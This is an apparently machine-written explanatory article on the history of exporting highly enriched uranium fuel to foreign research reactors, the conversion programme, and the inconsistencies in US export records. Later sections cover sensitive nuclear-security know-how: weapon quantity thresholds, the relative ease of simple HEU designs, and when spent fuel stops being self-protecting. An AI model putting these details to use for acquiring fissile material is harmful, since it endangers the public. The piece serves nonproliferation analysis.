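# Highly enriched uranium fuel for research reactors: its export, and the effort to convert the reactors and recover the fuel

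## How weapons-usable uranium came to fuel research reactors abroad

Universities, laboratories and isotope producers run research reactors to produce neutrons rather than electricity. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied such reactors to about 40 countries, and soon supplied many of them with highly enriched uranium, a fuel that can also form the core of a nuclear weapon. Since 1978, both suppliers, later joined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and others, have worked to convert the reactors to a fuel that is much harder to use in a weapon and to recover the exported uranium.

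### Enrichment

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is a lighter isotope, uranium-235, whose nucleus splits when a slow neutron hits it. Each split releases energy and a few more neutrons, and if enough of those split other nuclei, they sustain a chain reaction. This reaction is slow and steady in a reactor and nearly instantaneous in a bomb. Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235 by separating out some of the uranium-238.

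Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to only 3–5% uranium-235. Uranium below 20% is usually classed as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium above that as highly enriched (HEU), according to *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. All HEU can be used in weapons, though a bomb requires more of it at lower enrichment. Weapon-grade uranium is enriched to about 90% or more. The 20% line is not a physical threshold, and experts still disagree about it. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) want a lower limit for civilian fuel, but Cosgrove and Read (2024) reject their case in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*.

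### Many neutrons from a small core

The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) divides the work of these reactors into training, irradiation and neutron beams. Students and power-plant operators train on them. Technicians place samples in or near the core to make medical isotopes, identify trace elements or test how steel and fuel withstand radiation. Physicists direct beams of neutrons out through the shielding to study how the atoms in a material are arranged and how they move.

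A research reactor can be used for training at almost any power, but much of its other work depends on flux, the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second. A test reactor with 20 times the flux of a power station still needs three years to reproduce the exposure of a steel part meant to last 60 years in that station. In beam experiments, the number of neutrons reaching the sample limits what the physicist can learn, and the samples of interest have shrunk from crystals measured in inches to layers a few nanometres thick. Some isotopes, such as californium-252, form in useful amounts only where the flux is high enough for a nucleus to capture several neutrons in quick succession.

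A designer can raise a reactor's neutron flux by raising the power, which costs money, or by getting the same power out of a smaller core. A smaller core needs a lot of uranium-235 in a small space, which was difficult to achieve with the fuel of the 1950s. The typical fuel element was a set of thin plates, each with a layer of uranium-bearing material between two sheets of aluminium, and that layer held little uranium per cubic centimetre. Because the total amount of uranium in a plate was more or less fixed, the easy way to add uranium-235 was to raise the enrichment.

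*Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a secret 1954 staff paper from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, sets out what several US reactors would need if they switched from 93% to 20% fuel. Each fuel assembly in CP-5, a heavy-water reactor at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, held 102 grams of uranium. At 20% enrichment it would need 540 grams. Most of the increase would be uranium-238, but the uranium-235 would also have to rise, from 95.5 to 107 grams, to make up for the neutrons that uranium-238 absorbs. To fit all this in, the fuel layer would have to be 50% thicker and made from a mixture of uranium oxide and aluminium powder instead of the simpler uranium-aluminium alloy.

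High enrichment also makes fuel last longer. A reactor consumes uranium-235 as it runs, until the core can no longer sustain a chain reaction. A fuel plate that starts with more uranium-235 can stay in the core longer, so the operator buys and handles fewer plates.

Neutron flux in research reactors rose by nearly nine orders of magnitude in the 20 years after the first reactor of 1942, and the National Academies credit HEU with much of that rise. Flux levelled off in the mid-1960s at about 10<sup>15</sup> neutrons per square centimetre per second, because engineers could not remove heat fast enough beyond a certain power density.

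### Atoms for Peace and the 20% limit

The exports began as foreign policy. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers should contribute uranium and other fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new international agency for peaceful use. The previous administration had tried to keep the American nuclear monopoly for as long as it could. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace several motives for the change. Atoms for Peace, as the plan became known, was partly propaganda, meant to calm fear of the bomb at home and soften the American image abroad. Eisenhower also thought that the United States could spare the material more easily than the Soviet Union could. Another motive was commercial, since a country that bought an American research reactor might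 later buy an American power station.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the exports under bilateral agreements with safeguards. That August the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, directed that fuel for reactors abroad be below weapons grade, a term that had no official definition. Lawrence Hafstad, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of reactor development, was given the job of proposing one, which he did in the 1954 staff paper.

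Hafstad thought uranium enriched to 10% or less was safe in any quantity, but a reactor using 10% fuel might need two or three times as much uranium-235 as with 93% fuel. At 20%, it would need only 20 or 25% more. The 30-megawatt Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho would lose about a seventh of its neutron flux at the same power. These estimates were theoretical, as no American reactor then ran on such fuel. Hafstad proposed 20% as the ceiling for exports, and because he did not regard uranium between 10% and 20% as harmless, he also proposed a cap on how much of it any one country could hold. The cap did not last. Brown and Glaser point out that Hafstad had expected customers to want mostly very small reactors, but several bought 5-megawatt reactors modelled on the one in Idaho, and the first core for just one of these came close to the cap.

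The commission initially set aside 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and officials publicised the allocation at once. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) records that they presented it as proof of American good faith and as an answer to Soviet charges. Two weeks later the *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) set out plans for a reactor school at Argonne and for helping friendly countries build research reactors, including by supplying enriched fuel.

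### What each side expected

Turkey's agreement took effect first, on 10 June 1955, and more than 20 others, including Pakistan's, followed that year. Iran signed one in March 1957. In February 1956 Eisenhower released 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for use abroad, 200 times the original allocation, though much of it was for power stations that had not yet been built.

The American side of the bargain is well documented because officials had to account for it to the National Security Council. The State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1957) gave their objectives as keeping the American lead in peaceful atomic energy, binding the non-communist world together, heading off Soviet exploitation of the field, securing access to foreign uranium ore, and preventing diversion to weapons. They wrote openly of using regional nuclear projects to tie uncommitted Asian countries to those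 already closer to the United States. By then, six American manufacturers had sold 16 research reactors to 12 countries.

A partner country received training, technical information and leased fuel, and in some cases a grant of $350,000 towards the reactor. In return it promised peaceful use and accepted inspection. From early on, American policy also ordinarily required it to send used fuel to US plants for chemical processing, or to make another arrangement acceptable to Washington. The return of spent fuel became a large undertaking decades later.

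These papers describe the partners' hopes only as American officials saw them. The State Department and AEC reported that many developing countries had at first seen atomic energy as a quick way to a richer and healthier life, and American officials tried not to oversell it. Western Europe and Japan wanted electricity. India, and to a lesser degree Japan, did not want to depend on the United States, and India appeared determined to avoid safeguards altogether.

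The Soviet Union objected to the idea at first. In May 1954 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that spreading power reactors would spread the means of making bombs. His concern was reasonable, but the Soviet Union still joined in.

### From 20% to 90%

The 20% limit held for about three years, though never completely. In 1957 it already had exceptions for gram quantities and for limited amounts of fuel for materials testing reactors. In March 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission authorised exports of uranium enriched up to 90% for research and materials testing reactors, on condition that no core held more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235 and that the buyer accepted the stricter safeguards written into agreements on power reactors. A progress report by the commission and the State Department describes the change. Lay, the National Security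 Council's executive secretary, circulated the report that year in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

The report gives two reasons. Higher enrichment would make foreign reactors more efficient and economical, and American manufacturers had had "considerable difficulty in fabricating sound 20 per cent elements". The manufacturers were struggling to fit enough uranium into a plate. Rather than pay for the metallurgical work to solve that problem, the commission let them use a more dangerous material.

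The 8-kilogram condition was also less strict than it appears. The 5-megawatt reactors then on sale typically held 20–30 kilograms of 20% uranium, which contains 4–6 kilograms of uranium-235, so they would have met it easily. The condition applied only to fuel in the core, but a reactor that needs frequent refuelling can have several cores' worth of fresh fuel in the storeroom and more spent fuel in the pond.

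Some accounts put the start of HEU exports later. The US page of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019) dates it to the mid-1960s, when new high-power reactors abroad needed 90–93% fuel. The 1958 report establishes when exports were permitted. The later date probably reflects when the trade became large, since American exports peaked in 1967. Demand also came from existing reactors. Brown and Glaser found that most of those supplied by the US switched from LEU to HEU. These reactors had been running on 20% fuel, so it is hard to argue that their research depended on HEU.

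The Soviet Union also came to export HEU fuel. Its reach was modest at first. In 1957 American officials, who were assessing a rival, believed that outside the communist bloc it had offered more than isotopes and training only to Yugoslavia and Egypt. According to the Princeton physicist von Hippel (2004), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium From All Nuclear-Reactor Fuel Cycles*, the reactors that the nuclear powers exported first ran on LEU. Demand for higher flux and longer fuel life, together with looser export rules, then led to the use of HEU. Soviet-supplied fuel was often less enriched than American fuel. The unused fuel returned in 2002–2004 from Serbia, Romania, Bulgaria and Libya was enriched to either 80% or 36%. Both are HEU, but a weapon would require much more of the 36% material. China, Britain and France also exported a few reactors with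 small amounts of HEU.

By the mid-1970s most of the exported reactors ran on HEU, and most of those on weapon-grade uranium.

### The change of mind

India's nuclear test of 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped to supply, changed how people saw the Atoms for Peace trade. Argonne National Laboratory's *Global Threat Reduction Initiative* recounts that the US government, under Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, asked nuclear scientists for a technical way to stop using HEU. This led in 1978 to the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme (RERTR), with Argonne in charge of the technical work.

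The conversion effort first targeted foreign reactors of more than 1 megawatt that the United States was supplying with HEU. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017) explains that these reactors were chosen because their cores held several kilograms of HEU and needed regular refuelling, so each required continued HEU exports. A small university reactor, by contrast, may run for decades on one core.

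RERTR's engineers wanted a fuel that operators could substitute for the old one, with plates of the same shape that lasted as long. Each plate therefore had to hold more than five times as much uranium. This was the same manufacturing problem as in the 1950s, but this time the government was paying to solve it.

In 1980, an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle backed the aim, recommending enrichment of preferably 20% or less, a level it described as a fully adequate barrier to weapons use. Hafstad had been more cautious in 1954, when he wrote that a bomb made from 20% uranium would take "the utmost ingenuity" but did not rule one out. Nobody revived his cap on how much a country could hold.

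The Soviet Union started its own programme in 1978, also with the goal of LEU. By the time the country broke up in 1991, most Soviet-supplied reactors abroad had moved only as far as 36% fuel, and the programme then ran out of money.

New fuel alone could not have solved the problem. Von Hippel counted about a hundred underused HEU reactors worldwide that he thought should close, which would end their demand for HEU without requiring new fuel. Whether a reactor converts or closes, someone has to remove its old fuel. Spent HEU fuel typically retains more than half of its original HEU, and it becomes easier to handle, and therefore to steal, as its radioactivity declines over the years. The country that takes the uranium can blend it with less enriched material to make LEU, a process called downblending, or, in the case of spent fuel, put it in a geological repository. Until then, the HEU has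 only been moved, ideally to a better-guarded site.

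## Export records: how much was sent and how much came back

To recover exported uranium, a supplier has to know how much it sent and who has it now. American agencies have counted US exports several times since 1981, for different purposes and from different records, and their totals range from about 16 to 26 tonnes. The totals differ mostly because the agencies counted different things, and partly because of bad bookkeeping.

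### The 2014 report to Congress

The most thorough count is the *Report to Congress on the Current Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Exports* (2014) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear exports. Congress ordered the report in a 2012 law on medical isotopes. According to Horn and Emche (2015), *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium*, NRC staff reviewed nearly 1,700 export transactions and 1,400 import transactions, and compared them with nearly 800 export licences and licence amendments. They counted only HEU for research and test reactors, either as fuel or as targets, the pieces of uranium that operators irradiate to make medical isotopes.

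By this count, the United States exported about 22,600 kg to 35 countries between 1957 and 2012 and took back about 7,700 kg, mostly as used fuel. Twenty countries still held some of the rest. About 95% of the exports and 80% of the returns came before 1990, and the trade has since become small and irregular. Breaking Energy, a news site that obtained the report through a freedom of information request, gives 7 kg for 2011 and 196 kg for 2012.

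The NRC put further country-by-country information in a confidential annex because some of it came from foreign governments. Outsiders can therefore check that the published figures add up, but they can't verify most of the figures themselves.

### Earlier counts

The most recent public weights by country come from an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Senator Gary Hart asked for the audit in 1981, in a letter that quoted NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky as saying that "nobody keeps track of this material in a serious way".

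GAO's *Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) lists shipments totaling 16,303 kg to 43 countries since 1954. West Germany received 6,207 kg, France 4,550, Britain 2,141, Canada 1,393 and Japan 1,022. Together, these five received 94% of the total. Iran and Pakistan received 5.2 kg each, and nine countries, including Venezuela, received less than 50 grams.

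The table came from the Department of Energy's tracking database, and GAO's main finding was that this database was incomplete and inaccurate. Clerks had recorded exports before 1968 by hand, often on loose sheets with little detail, and some of the sheets were missing. When the department set up the computer system in 1968, it entered all earlier exports as a single total. American exports peaked in the late 1960s, so some of the years with the most exports are probably among the worst documented.

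The auditors asked for a printout on HEU abroad and waited a month for it. It contained negative shipments and miscalculated enrichment percentages. It listed 246 accounts in countries without nuclear weapons, where the IAEA was safeguarding 175 research reactors and a few fuel plants. It also showed about 13,000 kg of American HEU in those countries, net of returns, when the IAEA was safeguarding only about 11,000 kg there from all suppliers. The American figure should have been smaller, and officials could not explain the discrepancy. Burnup may explain part of it, because the database did not deduct uranium that reactors had consumed.

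The 13,000 kg figure is also hard to reconcile with GAO's table. Excluding Britain and France, which had nuclear weapons, the table's total is about 9,600 kg of uranium-235. If 13,000 kg of uranium contained that amount, its average enrichment would be 74% or less, but GAO describes HEU as typically 93% enriched.

Records of returns were no better, and the department's figures for spent fuel did not match those of the plants that had received it. Staff at one plant, Savannah River in South Carolina, reviewed more than 2,000 transactions. They found other materials entered as HEU, shipments missing from one set of records or the other, and shippers' estimates used in place of the plant's measured weights. GAO now lists its 1982 recommendations on the database as implemented, but its *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) found that the system still lacked enough information to track all the material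 supplied abroad.

The NRC made its own first attempt in January 1993, also on orders from Congress. Von Hippel cites its estimate that 17.5 tonnes of American HEU remained abroad in 51 countries. He puts total exports from 1957 to 1992 at 26 tonnes, probably rounded from the 25.6 tonnes that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies attributes to a 1996 Department of Energy report.

The Department of Energy was considering whether to take back spent fuel and needed to know how much might arrive. *Foreign Research Reactor Irradiated Nuclear Fuel Inventories Containing HEU and LEU* (Matos, 1994), from Argonne National Laboratory, estimated the amount from reactor data instead of shipping records. Matos used questionnaires that reactor operators had returned to the department and the IAEA, along with what Argonne already knew from its conversion work. He then projected the stock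 to 1996, 2001 and 2006, allowing for planned shutdowns and conversions.

Matos found 104 reactors in 41 countries. By January 1996 they would have about 14,300 irradiated fuel elements, which had contained 7,360 kg of uranium when new. Less than half of that, 3,303 kg, was HEU. The inventory covered only aluminium-based fuel and the uranium-zirconium fuel of TRIGA reactors, a common American design for training and research. Those were the types the United States had accepted under its previous take-back policy. He left out all fresh fuel and the fuel of fast reactors and several other designs.

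### Why the totals differ

| Count | What it covers | Weight | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1982 | Shipments since 1954, counting uranium-235 only | 16,300 kg | 43 |
| NRC, 1993, cited by von Hippel | HEU abroad in January 1993 | 17,500 kg | 51 |
| Matos, 1994 | Irradiated fuel of two types, forecast for January 1996, at its weight when new | 3,300 kg HEU, 4,100 kg LEU | 41 |
| Department of Energy, 1996, cited by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies | HEU exports | 25,600 kg | Not given |
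| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2014 | Exports of research reactor fuel and targets, 1957–2012 | 22,600 kg | 35 |

GAO's total is low partly because its table leaves out the uranium-238, which would add about 7% at 93% enrichment. The audit also does not cover the exports of the 1980s. Von Hippel puts American shipments at about 350 kg of uranium-235 a year before conversions cut demand. Eight or nine more years at that rate would bring the total to roughly 20.7 tonnes by 1990. The 2014 report implies about 21.5 tonnes by then, which is surprisingly close given the state of the database.

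The Department of Energy's total is 3 tonnes above the NRC's, which is harder to explain because the NRC covered a longer period and should have the higher figure. But the NRC excluded HEU exported for purposes other than research and test reactors, and the department may have included some of it, such as fuel for reactors built to demonstrate commercial designs. Von Hippel describes all 26 tonnes of the department's total as research reactor fuel, so either he used the term loosely or the NRC revised the old entries downwards.

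The 17.5 tonnes is the amount still abroad in 1993, not the total exported. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) calls it the amount exported, but this looks like a mistake, since both later counts of exports are well above it. Even as the amount still abroad, the figure does not quite fit the others. If the United States had exported 25.6 tonnes and 17.5 were still abroad, 8.1 tonnes must have come back or otherwise been removed from the accounts by 1993, but the NRC counted only 7.7 tonnes of returns up to 2012.

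The figures for early returns are harder to reconcile. In 1982 the Department of Energy's records showed that only about 7% of exported HEU, or a little over a tonne, had come back as spent fuel. If 80% of the NRC's 7.7 tonnes arrived before 1990, then about 5 tonnes either came back in the next eight years or had already come back but were missing from the 1982 figure. Given what GAO found in the return records, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

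The country counts are easier to reconcile. GAO's 43 countries include nine that received less than 50 grams each. Excluding them leaves 34, one short of the NRC's 35. The lists still differ, because GAO's table omits Jamaica and Chile, which had HEU fuel by the 1990s. Argonne National Laboratory's *Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel*, a reactor-by-reactor version of the inventory, shows that eight of Argonne's 41 countries, including Peru, Malaysia and Bangladesh, had 20% fuel only. Excluding those eight leaves 33, the number of countries that von Hippel says the 1996 take-back offer covered for HEU. The 1993 count of 51 countries remains unexplained, but it probably includes holders of trace amounts and countries that got American HEU second-hand.

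GAO's table lists only the first destination of each export, and a lot of HEU changed hands afterward. The large totals for France and Germany may include raw material for fuel factories with customers elsewhere. Both countries belong to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose members can transfer American uranium to each other without telling the US government. Von Hippel reports that by 1993, 4.4 tonnes had moved between Euratom countries, another 1.7 tonnes had gone from Euratom to countries outside it, and 0.55 tonnes had moved in the opposite direction.

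### The 14,900 kg that did not come back

Subtracting the NRC's returns from its exports leaves 14,900 kg. Hanks (2015), in *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium*, a presentation by an NRC safeguards analyst, breaks this down:

- 6,100 kg was still abroad.
- 4,300 kg had become LEU through downblending.
- 2,400 kg had burned up in reactors.
- 500 kg had ended up in processing waste.
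- 1,600 kg was unreconciled, meaning that the staff could not establish what had happened to it.

These figures add up exactly, but two of them are minimums. The report gives "more than" 4,300 kg downblended and "at least" 2,400 kg burned up, as quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US NRC releases report on the use of HEU in research reactors* (2014). The staff seem to have calculated the last item by subtracting the others from the total, which would make the figures add up even if some were inaccurate.

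Five countries held 95% of the 6,100 kg still abroad, all of it in Europe and Canada. The other 15 countries had about 300 kg between them. About 60% of the total was irradiated, so some 2,400 kg had apparently never been in a reactor. Fresh HEU needs far less processing than irradiated HEU before use in a weapon, and 2,400 kg is nearly 100 times the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one device.

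Much of the downblending probably happened in Europe. Von Hippel notes that Belgium and France chose to have their spent fuel, which originally contained about 2,000 kg of HEU, reprocessed in France instead of returning it. The French plant dissolves the used fuel, separates out the uranium and blends it down. Von Hippel also mentions HEU stored at Chalk River in Canada, left over from about 600 kg of isotope targets. This HEU presumably counts as material still abroad.

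The burnup figure may well be too low. Matos estimated that spent aluminium-based HEU fuel containing 2,983 kg of uranium when new would contain 1,965 kg by 1996, a loss of about a third, and that the remainder would still be HEU, with an average enrichment of 61%. The NRC's figures for irradiated stock abroad and downblended uranium total about 8,000 kg. If all of that had been used in reactors and lost a third of its original weight, about 4,000 kg would have burned up, about 1,600 kg more than the NRC counted. This calculation is rough, because some of the downblended uranium may never have been used and low-power reactors burn very little. But it suggests that much of the unreconciled 1,600 kg may no longer exist.

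The NRC staff attributed the gap more generally to missing foreign records and uncertainties in accounting for fuel and isotope production. Hanks also lists transfers between countries, the mixing of American HEU with other HEU, and national secrecy laws. According to Breaking Energy, the staff believed that the material was somewhere in the European Union and had no evidence of theft or diversion. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear theft, told the site that the gap was more of a "housekeeping issue" than a hard security concern. He is probably right, since Euratom's unreported transfers would produce such a gap. Still, 1,600 kg is about 7% of everything exported, and records with an uncertainty that large would not reveal the theft of a few kilograms.

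American HEU abroad apparently fell from 17.5 tonnes in 1993 to 6.1 tonnes in 2012, but shipments back to the United States explain only a small part of the drop. The NRC dates only about a fifth of the returns it counts, some 1.5 tonnes, to 1990 or later. The rest of the drop comes from downblending and burnup, some of it before 1993, the narrower scope of the later count, and the 1.6 tonnes that the NRC could not account for.

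### Soviet, Chinese, British and French exports

The public record of Soviet exports is much thinner, mostly counts of countries and fuel assemblies. Von Hippel names 16 countries in the programme to return Soviet and Russian HEU, not including Iraq, whose Soviet-supplied spent fuel had already gone back after the 1991 Gulf War. He also cites an estimate of 13,000 spent HEU assemblies of Russian origin at reactors in eastern and western Europe.

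The number of assemblies is difficult to convert into kilograms because Soviet designs varied so much. The five types that von Hippel lists each held between 37 and 430 grams of uranium-235 when new, so 13,000 assemblies would originally have contained between about 0.5 and 5.6 tonnes. The range can't be narrowed without knowing the mix of types.

The record is thin partly for political reasons. Congress twice ordered the NRC to report on American exports, and GAO published its criticism of the bookkeeping, but the Soviet Union had no equivalent oversight. Russia became less secretive after 1991 and then more secretive again, and details of even some recent deals are unclear. Von Hippel lists Russian shipments of 228 kg to France in 1998 and about 400 kg for a German reactor in 2001, but the size of another shipment to France in 2001 was not disclosed.

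Five of the 16 countries (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan) were part of the Soviet Union until 1991. Fuel that Moscow sent to their reactors before then was a domestic delivery, so even complete export records would not include it. Officials weigh Soviet-supplied HEU for its return, and those measurements are better evidence than the export records.

Chinese exports were tiny. China sold five miniature reactors to Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria, each with about 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% in a core that lasts for decades. Von Hippel says only that British and French exports were small.

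### What the ledgers leave out

Export records are most useful for tracking flows. They show that the trade peaked in the late 1960s, went mostly to a handful of rich allies, and had dwindled by 1990. The flows are less certain for recent years. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Exports of U.S. civilian HEU* (2019) uses licences to extend the record, and warns that actual shipments may differ from the licensed amounts and that their dates are normally secret. *NRC OKs Weapon-Grade Uranium Export to Belgium* (Schneidmiller, 2017) reports a licence for up to 144 kg of 93.2% enriched uranium, but Belgium may have received less than that.

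In 1982 the American database did not show whether exported HEU was fresh, irradiated or reprocessed, or where in a country it had gone. The Department of Energy told GAO that it had not designed the system to record this, that most partners might resent new reporting duties, and that tracking the material abroad was the job of the IAEA and Euratom. But the IAEA does not give its member states the results of its inspections in other countries, so the United States could not use them to correct its own records.

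Little had changed by 2011. GAO found that for the 1993 report, American agencies had been able to verify the location of only 1,160 of the 17,500 kg. The agencies were reconciling inventories annually with five partners. GAO recommended that they do so with all partners, but they rejected this as unnecessary. The NRC added in 2014 that if the United States demanded such data, it would have to offer dozens of countries the same data about its own facilities. This is a fair objection to a worldwide system, but a weaker one to a system limited to HEU, since five countries hold nearly all of what is left.

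Export records also don't show how well the material is guarded, which can only be checked by visiting the sites. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) reported that American officials had not inspected security at 11 foreign sites in more than 20 years. Together, these sites held over 3,500 kg of US-origin HEU, more than half of the 6,100 kg that the NRC had counted abroad.

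## Calculations and theft reports: what the fuel could be used for

The danger of poor security at a site depends on what a thief could do with the fuel, which export records cannot show. The public evidence is a set of calculations, mostly by physicists outside government, and a few reports of thefts. Governments keep their own weapons calculations secret, and a theft becomes known only when someone notices the loss or catches the thief.

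### Why HEU worries analysts more than plutonium

A weapon requires less plutonium than HEU, but analysts who study nuclear terrorism worry more about HEU because it works in the simplest type of nuclear weapon, the type dropped on Hiroshima. Plutonium requires a more demanding design. Von Hippel notes that experts disagree about whether terrorists could master that design, but few dispute that the simple one is much easier to build or that its builders could expect it to work without a test.

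HEU is also easier to handle. *The Final Stretch* (Pomper, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is only weakly radioactive, which makes it relatively safe to carry and hard to detect.

The National Academies estimated that civilian users worldwide held slightly more than 60 tonnes of HEU in 2015, about a twentieth of military stocks. But a terrorist needs only enough for one bomb, and many research reactors belong to small institutions that cannot afford military-level security. Governments can also misuse the fuel, as Iraq tried to do in 1990.

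### How much a weapon needs and how much a site holds

The usual yardstick is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg, which counts only the contained uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is the approximate amount for which the IAEA cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb, allowing for losses in processing, although people often describe it as the minimum needed for one. The US Department of Energy assumes a different adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. The IAEA bases the frequency of its inspections on its significant quantities, so halving one would roughly double the inspections required. Any change is politically difficult because the agency is short of money.

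The figures had a weak technical basis when American officials proposed them. In an October 1977 cable to its embassies, the State Department suggested 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg for uranium-235 in more enriched uranium and 75 kg for uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, the same numbers the IAEA uses now. *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978) told the NRC's commissioners that the criteria came mainly from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and that nobody had done a formal study. The NRC's staff also worried that readers would take the numbers to mean that smaller thefts did not matter.

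Still, 25 kg is a reasonable benchmark. Von Hippel gives 15–25 kg for an early weapon of the harder type and about 50 kg for the simple type. A terrorist group that could build only the simple type would therefore need about two significant quantities.

Few reactor cores contain that much. In 2000 only nine countries had an HEU-fuelled research reactor with more than 10 kg of uranium-235 in its core. But sites also hold HEU outside the core. Von Hippel reported in 2004 that the Department of Energy had identified 128 research reactors and associated facilities with at least 20 kg of HEU on site.

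The 20 kg is the weight of all the uranium, so the 128 sites did not necessarily each have enough for a bomb. At 93% enrichment, 20 kg would include 18.6 kg of uranium-235, about three-quarters of a significant quantity, and at 36% only about 7 kg. Other sites hold far more. The National Academies single out critical assemblies, mock-ups of reactor cores that run at almost no power, some of which have hundreds or thousands of kilograms of barely used HEU.

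### A year's fuel for a 10-megawatt reactor

A site with a small core can hold a lot of HEU because the core needs regular refuelling. In an example from von Hippel, a 10-megawatt reactor runs at 80% of capacity over the year and discharges its fuel at 35% burnup. It needs fresh fuel containing about 10 kg of uranium-235 a year:

1. The reactor produces 10 megawatts × 365 days × 0.8 = 2,920 megawatt-days of heat.
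2. Splitting a gram of uranium-235 releases roughly one megawatt-day. Some nuclei absorb a neutron without splitting, so the reactor consumes about 1.2 grams for each megawatt-day, or 2,920 × 1.2 = about 3,500 grams a year.
3. Those 3.5 kg are 35% of the uranium-235 that the fuel contained when new, so the new fuel must contain 3.5 ÷ 0.35 = 10 kg.

The other 6.5 kg leaves the core in spent fuel. If the operator ships none of this fuel away for ten years, the cooling pond will contain 65 kg of uranium-235, more than two significant quantities, although the core of such a reactor typically holds 1 to 10 kg.

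The result is sensitive to burnup. At 50% burnup, the same reactor would need only 7 kg a year. Germany's 20-megawatt FRM-II would have a much lower burnup. Its core contains 8 kg of weapon-grade uranium, and von Hippel expected it to need five cores a year, or 40 kg. With the same running time and consumption as in the example, it would use up only about 7 kg of that, leaving more than 80% of the uranium-235 in the spent fuel. In 2004, 20 research reactors in 11 countries ran on weapon-grade uranium at powers above 10 megawatts.

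### Spent fuel that protects itself, for a while

A person can safely carry fresh fuel by hand. Fuel that has just left a high-power reactor would kill anyone who stood near it without shielding, because splitting uranium leaves highly radioactive fragments called fission products. If unshielded fuel gives off more than about 1 gray (100 rad) an hour at 1 metre, IAEA guidance and American regulations treat it as self-protecting and allow lighter security.

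The threshold dose rate is dangerous but not immediately disabling. A dose of about 4 grays kills roughly half of untreated people, usually after several weeks. At the threshold, a thief would take hours to receive that dose, so the standard relies on the thief wanting to survive. Pomper and colleagues apply a stricter test, whether the material would incapacitate the thief, and find that by this test HEU waste stops being self-protecting within months.

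The dose rate drops steeply at first, as the fission products with short half-lives decay. After about ten years, most of the remaining penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. Fuel with a dose rate of 2 grays an hour at that point will reach the threshold about 30 years later. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so the amount a thief could recover stays the same. Any spent fuel still in storage from the export peak of the 1960s has been cooling for half a century.

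Fuel from low-power reactors and critical assemblies may never reach the threshold, because it accumulates few fission products. Old spent fuel still needs more processing than fresh fuel, but a reactor that relied on radiation to keep thieves away in 1975 may need a much stronger guard force now, and its budget has probably shrunk.

### Known thefts

The best-documented theft happened in 1992 at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a fuel manufacturer in Podolsk, near Moscow. Von Hippel recounts that a worker carried weapon-grade uranium out of the plant tens of times over several months, each time taking less than the error in the plant's measurements of its stock. He had 1.5 kg when an unrelated investigation exposed him. One night in November 1993, thieves broke into a fuel store at the Sevmorput naval shipyard near Murmansk and took submarine fuel containing 4.5 kg of HEU.

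Neither theft took place at a research reactor, so they are better evidence of how badly Russia guarded HEU in those years than of the risk at reactors abroad. Both amounts were also well short of what a bomb requires. The closest case at a reactor involved no theft. Unnamed sources in the Russian special services said that the Chechen group that took 700 hostages in a Moscow theatre in October 2002 had considered seizing a reactor at the city's Kurchatov Institute. The group reportedly wanted to threaten to blow it up and contaminate Moscow, though unnamed officials are a weak source for what the group intended. Von Hippel points out that the group could equally well have stolen the reactor's HEU.

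In November 2001 the IAEA reported 18 cases since 1993 in which someone had stolen small amounts of HEU or plutonium. It keeps the details confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved reactor fuel. The count starts a year too late to include Podolsk. Much of what the public knows about Russian cases comes from newspaper reports in the years just after the Soviet Union broke up.

The largest gap in the data is thefts that nobody noticed. At Podolsk the accounts showed nothing wrong, and without the unrelated investigation the case might not be known today. A short list of incidents is therefore only weak evidence that thefts are rare.

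### Could terrorists build a bomb?

Sceptics accept that HEU is dangerous but think a terrorist group would almost certainly fail to use it. The political scientist John Mueller makes the best-known case for this view in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He lists 20 tasks a group would have to complete, such as finding corrupt insiders, moving the material without detection and recruiting skilled people who keep quiet. If the group had an even chance at each task, its odds of completing all 20 would be about one in a million.

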